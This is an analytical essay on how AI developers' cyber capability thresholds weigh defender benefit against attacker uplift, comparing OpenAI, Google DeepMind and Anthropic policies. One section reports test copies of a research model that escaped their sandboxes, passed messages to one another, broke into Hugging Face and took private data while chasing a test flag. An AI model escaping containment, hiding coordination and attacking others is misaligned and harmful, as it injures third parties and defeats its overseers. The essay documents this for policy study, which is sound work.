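# Weighing defender benefit against attacker uplift in AI cyber threshold decisions

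## What is weighed when a developer judges a model's cyber capability

Large language models can read source code, find flaws and write programs that exploit them. Attackers want this ability so they can break into computer systems, and the people who build and protect those systems want it so they can fix the flaws first. A company that trains such a model therefore has to decide how much of this ability is dangerous enough to require special precautions, and whether the benefit to defenders should count in that decision.

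Most leading developers set out how they make this judgement in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and what the company will do about them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, defined in advance, that trigger safeguards or limits on release. Safeguards limit harmful use or behaviour. They include training models to refuse certain requests, screening traffic with classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block suspect exchanges), monitoring accounts and checking who the user is. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum is an industry body whose members include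 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### One flaw, two uses

Suppose thousands of browsers, phones and office programs include the same code library for decoding images. The library reserves memory according to the picture size recorded in the image file, then copies the picture in without checking that the data fit. If the file contains more data than the recorded size, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. To find this flaw, a person or a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and build a file that makes the program crash. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point, and the crashing file is equally useful to both.

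The attacker then arranges the surplus bytes so that the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. A working method for doing this is called an exploit. The defender adds the missing check, confirms that the file no longer crashes the program, and publishes a patch. The two jobs overlap even at this stage, because maintainers often want a working exploit to judge how serious a flaw is. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it.

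A developer can hardly train a model to repair software flaws well without also teaching it how to attack them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of the model Astra on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began reporting both to the maintainers, so the same test run that produced evidence of danger also provided a starting point for two repairs.

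Attacker uplift is the added chance, scale or severity of successful attacks that comes from access to a model. Defender benefit is the harm avoided because defenders have access to it. Gross harm is the added harm from attackers' use of the model, and net harm is gross harm minus defender benefit. Benefit-netting is the practice of making that subtraction before judging a risk acceptable.

### Four points at which defender benefit can enter

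Defender benefit can affect four of a developer's decisions: where to set the threshold, whether a model has crossed it, whether to release a model that has, and who may use that model.

A company that expects defenders to keep pace with attackers can set a higher capability threshold. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and justifies High partly by the worry that automated attacks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance", so the state of defence helps explain where that threshold sits. Meta's threshold refers to defenders directly. One of its three cyber outcomes, reproduced in the comparison of industry thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software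 "before defenders can find and patch them". Under that wording, whether a given model crosses the threshold could depend on how quickly defenders patch.

Developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it. Defender benefit would affect this judgment if a company discounted strong attack results because defenders would soon have the same tool. OpenAI did not do this for Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. All the evidence OpenAI gave concerned attack. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also chained several flaws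 in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. Practice may differ elsewhere, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks mention a model's effect on defenders as a factor in assessing risk.

Once a model is above the threshold, a company can defend its release in several ways. It can argue that safeguards have made the residual risk small enough, which is the test OpenAI applies. It can argue that other available models already give attackers the same help, so the marginal risk, meaning the risk this release adds, is low. Or it can argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Only this last argument depends on defender benefit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for it in the rules on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection against theft for each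 dangerous capability, but may depart from that level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For cyber capability, it recommends a fairly modest starting level. It reasons that, given the potential for automated cyber-defence and for social adaptation after a theft, the benefits of stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

Choosing who can use a model is the narrowest of the four decisions. Anthropic blocks most cyber work on its generally available models, but since October 2026 security professionals who pass its vetting have been able to apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak Blue. The industry calls this approach trusted access, in which a company considers the defensive benefit of specific people doing specific work. The company therefore does not need to estimate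 whether attackers or defenders would gain more if everyone had the model.

Much of the disagreement over cyber thresholds comes from treating these decisions as one. "Defenders need this model" is a good reason for trusted access, and it is compatible with a very strict threshold, because vetted defenders can use a model that the public cannot. It is a reason for general release only if defenders gain more than attackers when both have the model. To raise the threshold for this reason, a company would have to predict that defenders will gain more from models that do not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum's advice shows how easily the decisions are confused. It lists setting thresholds, judging that a model has reached one and choosing sufficient safeguards, and adds that as part of this process firms "must also weigh and consider defender benefits". Firms could follow that advice in very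 different ways, such as by raising the threshold or by opening a programme for vetted users.

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds with severe harm in mind, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High in cybersecurity when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection) or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that would be useful in a real attack).

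Critical also has two alternative conditions. One is that a model equipped with tools can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The other is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal. High calls for safeguards before OpenAI releases a model to users, whereas Critical calls for them while the model is still in development. OpenAI says it would halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

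This text dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but it still applied the 2025 wording when it placed Astra at Critical two weeks later. Nearly the same wording appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. There it marks the second and third of three tiers of cyber risk, and the standard of harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Nearly the same description of ability is therefore paired with two standards of harm whose dollar amounts differ more than a hundredfold.

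Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. The current version of the framework (3.1, dated 17 April 2026) introduced a lower class of threshold for significant but not severe harm in some other risk areas and left the cyber wording unchanged.

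Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, described a worrying ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" but deferred setting a threshold because the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without settling the question. Earlier comparisons by the Frontier Model Forum and by Jackson and colleagues include the version 2.2 description in their tables of thresholds, so readers can easily miss that Anthropic has none.

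Anthropic has since updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times, most recently to version 3.4, in force since 8 July. Anthropic's (2026) change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 cover a clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, new arrangements for outside review and a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changed thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. None of these changes involves a cyber threshold. Anthropic does restrict cyber work in practice, so the gap is in what it commits to in advance. Jackson and colleagues also point to a separate compliance document in which Anthropic sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers of risk.

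### Ability and harm

OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, which testers can largely determine by testing the model on protected systems. Google DeepMind's are based on how much harm to expect, which also depends on how many people would attack, whom they would attack and how well the victims could protect themselves. Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's thresholds capability-oriented and Google DeepMind's outcome-oriented, and point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's level.

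Not everyone classifies them this way. The Frontier Model Forum labels Google DeepMind's threshold a capability threshold, and Jackson and colleagues list it as one. Google DeepMind's method partly supports that label, because it traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then defines the level as the smallest set of capabilities that would suffice. But the published cyber wording does not list those capabilities, so anyone who applies it as written has to estimate harm.

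What such an estimate involves is visible in the model that Anterola and colleagues use. For each route of attack, expected annual harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by each success. The additional harm from AI is the difference between this figure with AI and the figure without it, added up over all routes.

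Counting the benefit to defenders can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attack users of the image library 1,000 times a year, succeed in 2 per cent of attempts and do $1 million of damage with each success. Expected harm is $20 million a year. A new model then lets them make 1,500 attempts a year and succeed in 3 per cent of them. Expected harm rises to $45 million, so the gross harm from the model is $25 million. Now suppose the maintainers use the same model to find and patch flaws, and only 1.5 per cent of the 1,500 attempts succeed. Expected harm falls to $22.5 million, so the defender benefit is $22.5 million and the net harm is $2.5 million. If a company had set its threshold at $10 million of additional harm, the model would exceed it measured by gross harm but fall well below it measured by net harm.

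The result under a threshold like OpenAI's would be the same either way, because the maintainers' work does not make the model less capable. However, OpenAI refers to hardened targets, so if defenders raise the general standard of protection, a later model has to achieve more to meet the threshold. A capability threshold can therefore reflect actual progress in defence, but not forecast progress, because testers can only measure a model against defences that already exist.

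Google DeepMind's definition can be read as gross or net, though the gross reading fits a little better. The definition requires the harm to come about through uplift with attacks, and Google DeepMind discusses automated defence elsewhere, in its reasons for the level of security. The net reading remains possible because the definition makes a comparison with a world without generative AI, where defenders would lack it as well as attackers. Taken literally, the difference in expected harm would therefore include everything defenders had gained from AI.

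The two kinds of threshold also require companies to estimate harm at different times. A company with a capability threshold makes its main judgement about harm once, when it writes the threshold, and after that it tests for ability. Defender benefit can influence where the company sets the threshold, but it has no obvious role in the verdict on a particular model. A company with a harm-based threshold has to estimate harm afresh for every model, and each time it can count defender benefit or leave it out. This makes harm-based thresholds more flexible, but the Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds set directly in terms of risk hard to apply reliably, because future risks are so uncertain. It regards capability as easier to measure, though a less direct guide to danger. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in its members' cyber policies.

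### Four positions

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what a developer should do with defender benefit. Some would count only offensive capability, so a model able to mount serious attacks would cross the threshold however much it might also help defenders. Others would judge the net effect and accept a highly capable model if defenders could expect to gain at least as much as attackers. A narrower proposal is to consider defender benefit only when deciding which vetted people receive capabilities that remain blocked for everyone else, and not in thresholds or general release decisions. Some distrust any weighing of benefit against harm, because a company that wants to release a model can always promise enough future benefit to defenders, and no evidence available at the time could prove the promise false.

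## The case for counting offensive capability alone

The strictest of the four positions is that a developer judging whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold should consider only what the model can do to a target. People who hold this view can still value defensive uses, but they think that value should be weighed in some other decision. Their arguments for this vary in strength.

### What a developer can test before release

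Developers can measure a model's offensive capability in a laboratory before release. Testers give the model flawed software containing a secret string, called a flag, and see whether it can break in and recover the flag. Or they place the model in a simulated network, called a cyber range, and record how far it gets. The net effect on security depends on what happens after release: how many criminals use the model, whom they attack, how many software maintainers use it, and how soon their users install the patches.

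*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the closely related choice between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. One example in the paper is a limit, in percentage points, on how much the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage may rise. The researchers consider risk thresholds better in principle, because capability is only a rough proxy for danger.

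Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies should then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and use this to find the level of capability at which a model without safeguards would exceed the limit. When deciding about a particular model, they should rely mainly on its capabilities.

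Subtracting defender benefit from gross harm makes the estimate harder still, because the company needs every quantity that goes into gross harm and also needs forecasts about defenders.

The tests also have weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may do well on a public challenge because its training data included the solution, and that cyber ranges usually have no defenders. Developers also equip their models with different tools, which makes results hard to compare. Still, these are errors in measuring something that exists at the time of the test, and testers can reduce them with more and better tests.

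A larger gap in the argument from testing is that developers can test defensive skill too, for instance by asking a model to repair a flaw and checking whether the repair holds. They cannot test the real-world effects of either attack or defence. The argument therefore favours measured ability over forecast effects, but it gives no reason why a high score for repairing software should not offset a high score for breaking into it. Ruling that out requires an argument about the harms themselves.

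### Rare disasters and the people who suffer them

OpenAI wrote its thresholds to address disasters. Much of what defenders gain from a model is far smaller in scale, such as a flaw fixed before anyone exploited it or a breach contained in hours instead of days. Someone who weighs defender gains against attacker uplift will accept a small added chance of catastrophe if there are enough of these small gains. Some regulators in other dangerous industries don't treat large and small harms as interchangeable.

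Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill:

P(10 × N deaths) ≤ 10⁻⁵ / N²

Regulators limit the yearly probability of an accident to 1 in 100,000 if it would kill 10 people, 1 in 10 million if it would kill 100, and 1 in a billion if it would kill 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. If regulators cared only about the average number of deaths per year, a tenfold fall would be enough. The extra strictness reflects an aversion to large accidents as such. A company that shared this aversion would accept a risk of disaster only if the many small benefits added up to much more than the expected harm.

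There is little agreement on how strong this aversion should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. The argument also depends on defenders' gains being small, and some are not. Repairing the software that controls a power grid could prevent the kind of disaster that the thresholds exist to avert. That benefit would be as rare and as large as the harm from an attack, so an aversion to large accidents would count in its favour.

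An advocate of offence-only thresholds can answer that a developer that has been too cautious can release its model a month later, but nobody can undo an attack that has killed thousands of people. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This is a good reason for caution when the evidence is unclear, but a weaker one if attackers are likely to find the grid flaw during that month.

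Netting can also produce a favourable total that hides who gains and who loses. A bank with a large security team may use a new model to find and fix hundreds of flaws. A small hospital running old software may have nobody to do the same, and its patients suffer when criminals use the model to shut down the hospital's computers. The developer earns money from the bank and, if its safeguards fail, from the criminals too.

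Other industries have rules that respond to this problem. Koessler and colleagues mention that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons. They also list the consent of the people affected as a possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. People who depend on insecure computers have not consented to a model's release. The harm they suffer is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction, so Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators set the limits than companies.

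This argument is a reason not to add everyone's gains and losses into one total, but it does not require disregarding defenders altogether. A company could, for example, count only the protection a model gives the people most exposed to attack. This rule would be hard to meet, because the company would have to show that the hospital gained as well as the bank.

### A line fixed in advance

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent a great deal on it, and competitors may be about to release something similar. Koessler and colleagues expect companies in this position to find reasons to accept the risk they have measured, so they recommend setting the risk limit before anyone knows the result. They also acknowledge that a fixed limit gives a company a motive to produce low risk estimates, and that the estimates are uncertain enough to allow it.

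A capability threshold reduces that freedom but does not remove it. If expert testers have seen a model take full control of a hardened operating system, the company's hopes cannot change that result. But if the company can then subtract expected defender benefit, it again has a large, uncertain quantity to adjust when it most wants a favourable answer.

Koessler and colleagues use "risk" to cover only harm, but they say benefits matter when someone chooses how much risk to accept, so a technology with greater benefits can justify a laxer limit. They discuss safety guidance from other industries that tells people to disregard benefits once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. They think this guidance applies when someone uses a limit, and insist that whoever defines the limit should always consider benefits. They allow that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates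 suggest is too lax, if the capabilities are valuable enough. They also warn that a company will set thresholds too strictly if it asks only whether a capability could cause a disaster and ignores the likelihood, which society may reduce by strengthening its defences.

The paper therefore supports a moderate version of the offence-only position, in which defender benefit can influence where the threshold is set but not how a particular model is judged against it. Excluding defender benefit from both would require a further argument, and it is hard to see what that would be. A threshold set without considering benefits could be placed at almost any level, including one that today's ordinary programming tools would exceed.

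Some evidence suggests that a company can keep to a threshold it set in advance, even under pressure. OpenAI defined its Critical level in April 2025. In August 2026, it found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that many of these tasks were still on hold. It described the wider effort to secure its research as having brought "great cost and delays". But the company was also responding to a serious security incident the month before, so the threshold was not the only reason for these measures.

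The company that sets such a threshold can also change it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced a revision only after Astra had reached that level. If the revision is laxer, the original threshold will have held only until a model crossed it, whereas a stricter revision would look like learning from experience.

### OpenAI's release procedure

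The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes close to judging models by offensive capability alone. It starts with automated tests, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each would suggest that a model had reached a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, put it on its most powerful settings and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

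Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper study, such as trials by human experts.

If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report identifies how severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each path to it, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue harmful actions of their own accord.

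The group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists four things for it to consider:

- the model's level of capability
- the severe harms associated with that capability
- the safeguards and how effective they are
- the baseline risk from other companies' models, including the safeguards on them

The list does not include expected benefit. Its fourth item allows a comparison with what attackers could already use, but this does not measure what defenders would gain. After its review, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

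OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. It can reject the group's advice or act without it, and it can accept any residual risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not specify what the leadership should weigh at this stage, so an executive could approve a release because of its value to defenders even though neither report mentioned that value. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major releases, with some redactions, which gives outsiders a limited check.

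OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same pattern. Whether residual risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of harm and on the safeguards, with safety margins added. As one such margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Subtracting the benefit to defenders would favour release in these uncertain cases, where OpenAI's policy favours caution.

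Defence does appear elsewhere in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI explains the danger of High capability partly as a threat to the balance between attack and defence. Its guidelines for what to do once a model reaches High include contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, along with security controls and safeguards against misuse. For Critical, OpenAI mentions neither the balance nor defensive tools, and the only guideline is to halt development.

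The balance thus helps explain why OpenAI worries about High capability, and defensive tools are part of its response. Neither gives the Safety Advisory Group a reason to find that a model falls short of High or to accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a short announcement of the framework, treats benefits similarly. It predicts that some of AI's most transformative benefits will come from the capabilities the framework tracks, and gives this as a reason to invest early in measurement and safeguards so that the company can safely release models with those capabilities.

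### When the model itself is the attacker

The usual comparison between people who attack and people who defend leaves out models that attack without being told to. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, mainly a research model for internal use only, under reduced safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks.

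OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Many copies of the model were working at once, and some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. They also used that service to reach the internet and look for solutions. They broke into Hugging Face using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown flaws, then ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most already had the flag but carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the grading program would also check how they had obtained it.

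Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

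Neither criminals nor outside defenders had access to the research model, so a forecast of how the two groups would use it after release would have missed this harm. A measure of offensive capability at least reflects the danger, because the ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws matters whether a criminal or the model itself uses it. In explaining High capability, OpenAI had already raised the concern that a model might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, and it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use.

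Even so, the incident supports offence-only thresholds less than it first appears to. Someone who favours netting could count such accidents on the harm side. Capability thresholds also did not prevent the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed at High, took a smaller part in it, and OpenAI had not yet assigned any model to Critical, the level at which it requires safeguards throughout development. The clearest lesson is that a company may act too late if it waits until release to respond to offensive capability, regardless of how it treats defender benefit.

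### The harm done by withholding a model

The same incident is the best evidence for the main objection to offence-only thresholds, which is that safeguards can hurt defenders and a threshold that ignores benefits to defenders never counts this harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

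The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Without such a model, the safeguards would have slowed the victim but not the intruder. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later argued for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

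Supporters of the offence-only position reply that a company can consider the benefit to defenders after a model has crossed the threshold. Crossing it leads to safeguards, which the company can design to give investigators help that anonymous users don't get, without understating the danger found in testing. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards, so even the highest threshold need not keep a model from defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready to run on their own equipment before an attack begins.

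The reply is sound if someone does consider the benefit later. OpenAI's procedure doesn't require either of its two reports to estimate what defenders would lose from a delay or an overly broad block. The Safety Advisory Group aims to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can, but this protects defenders only if the group's members know what defenders need. A third report on what defenders would lose if access were withheld would fill the gap, and OpenAI could require it without changing its thresholds.

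The reply fails altogether if a developer cannot devise adequate safeguards. Under OpenAI's rule for Critical models, development then stops, and there is no later stage at which to consider defenders. An offence-only threshold would then deny the model to everyone, including people who could have used it to prevent attacks. Anyone defending that result has to argue that the disaster the model might cause is worse, or harder to reverse, than any it might have helped prevent.

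## The case for letting the net effect decide

A company that withholds a powerful model prevents some attacks but also leaves some flaws unrepaired. People who would let the net effect decide want the company to count both. They would support a release even if it made attackers very capable, as long as the world would be more secure with the release than without it.

### The argument and its value judgement

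The argument has four steps:

1. The skill of finding and exploiting software flaws serves attackers and defenders alike.
2. Refusing to release a skilled model therefore costs some security as well as preserving some.
3. Harm matters equally whether a released model contributed to it or a withheld model would have prevented it.
4. A developer that counts only attacker uplift will therefore sometimes withhold a model whose release would have reduced total harm.

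Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims with good support. Astra's two zero-days in V8 were useful for both attack and repair, and safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigators during an incident. Step 3 is a value judgement. People will reject it if they think a company bears more responsibility for attacks it assisted than for attacks it failed to prevent, or if they are strongly averse to large disasters.

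Under an offence-only rule, a company restricts a model when the expected yearly harm from attacker uplift exceeds a set limit. Under the simplest net rule, it restricts the model when that harm exceeds the harm the model helps defenders avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is $10 million. If a model would add $25 million of harm through attackers and help defenders avoid $40 million, a company that follows the offence-only rule gives up a net $15 million of protection. The net rule is stricter, however, for models that mainly help attackers. A model that writes excellent extortion messages but is nearly useless for repairing code might add $8 million of harm and help defenders avoid $1 million. Only the offence-only rule would permit its release without special safeguards.

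In these examples the company knows U and B. Real companies have only estimates, and if those are bad enough, a crude rule can do better than a sophisticated one. An advocate of netting can rightly reply that leaving B out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but that estimate at least errs in a known direction. The four steps show that an offence-only rule has a downside, and its size depends on how often defenders gain more than attackers.

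### Saxe's case that defenders gain more

Security researcher Joshua Saxe (July 2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders are well placed to gain more than attackers. He starts from the claim that making new cyber capabilities public is "not obviously bad for safety", because the result depends on who adopts them, how, and how fast.

Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Defenders control the software and infrastructure under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They may also have more to gain, because they are already losing. A skilled, well-funded team can break into any organisation it chooses, as anyone who has ordered a penetration test (a break-in commissioned to find weaknesses) can confirm. This gives defenders a strong reason to adopt AI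 quickly. As evidence, Saxe points to social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. AI tools for it have been widely available for a few years, and attackers have not completely changed how they work.

Evidence could confirm or refute all of these claims, although Saxe's short post contains no figures. The claim about numbers is very probably true as a headcount, but headcount may matter less once models do the work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour used to protect most targets. A sophisticated exploit took expertise and long effort, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable victims or used generic tools against thousands. With AI agents, one group can tailor attacks to thousands of systems and make a profit even if most attempts fail.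 If that is right, AI removes the labour shortage that made the small number of attackers matter.

Computing power helps defenders only where they use it for security. Banks and cloud companies have plenty, but a volunteer who maintains an image library may have none to spare. Some attackers also work for governments with large budgets. A useful comparison would be between the amounts of computing power each side uses to search the same piece of software, rather than the totals each side owns.

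Saxe's best premise is that defenders control the software, because this advantage comes from their position and would remain even if resources changed. A company can run a model over its private source code and fix the flaws it finds before any attacker sees the program. The advantage is greatest for new software. Older programs already run on millions of machines, where attackers can study them at leisure, and a fix protects each machine only after its operator installs it.

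The claim that defenders are already losing comes with a prediction that losing will make them adopt AI quickly. The claim may be true of organisations that are worth a skilled team's time. But many others have escaped tailored attacks because nobody thought them worth the effort, and they still have a lot to lose if such attacks come to take little effort. Saxe's own list of the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks gives some reason to doubt the prediction. It includes administrators' login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts that need only a password, and old software with known flaws. Defenders have known how to fix these for years and have had a strong motive to do so.

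The evidence from social engineering is suggestive at best, partly because writing a convincing message is a different skill from breaking a hardened operating system. Zhuo and colleagues think that even if attackers make little use of AI agents at first, this is unlikely to last. Phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for stealing passwords, were also unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them because they were cheap. Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling" two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in and two months before OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, so he was describing an earlier generation of models.

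Saxe has better support for his view that attackers have mostly used AI to improve existing tactics. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from the previous nine months. It treats the mass production of exploits as less worrying than AI's use across the whole course of an attack, where criminals can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. These findings support Saxe's view of the kind of help attackers get, but they are less reassuring about the amount, since familiar tactics can do much more damage at greater speed and scale.

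Saxe also expects that attackers will not rely heavily on closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. But some attackers have used them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Anthropic did catch these attackers, and it has used what it learned from misuse to update its classifiers. The number of bans doesn't show how many attackers went undetected, or how many used another model instead.

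Saxe concludes from this that developers should make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly because of the danger of democracies running their computer systems on models under Chinese control. He concedes that these releases would make attackers more capable. His argument for open-weight models still rests on net effect, but the deciding benefit is political independence, and help to defenders is secondary.

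Zhuo and colleagues agree with Saxe that attackers will acquire these skills whatever developers do, and that defenders need them too, but they reach a different conclusion. They would confine the strongest offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and release only defensive agents trained on what the offensive ones find. They also cite research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. Their disagreement with Saxe is a factual one about which side gains more from wide access.

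### Anthropic's policy on benefits and costs

Anthropic has made weighing benefits part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, it described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped that commitment and presented the policy partly as a way to ensure that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", wording that remains in version 3.4.

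Two of Anthropic's reasons bear on the choice between thresholds and net effect. First, it argues that total risk depends on every developer, so the world could end up less safe if a careful company paused while others carried on with weaker protections. Second, it found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. This ambiguity weakens the claim that capability thresholds spare a company difficult judgements, although it does not make benefits easier to measure.

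The current decision rule is looser than the phrase about benefits and costs suggests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not for each release, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, it has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks. But it sets no minimum ratio of benefit to risk, and this part of the policy does not commit it to stop if it concludes that the benefits do not justify the risks.

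Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic could now conclude that risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. They worried at first that dropping the implied promise to pause would make such deployments more likely. They later viewed the change more favourably because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

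Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose.

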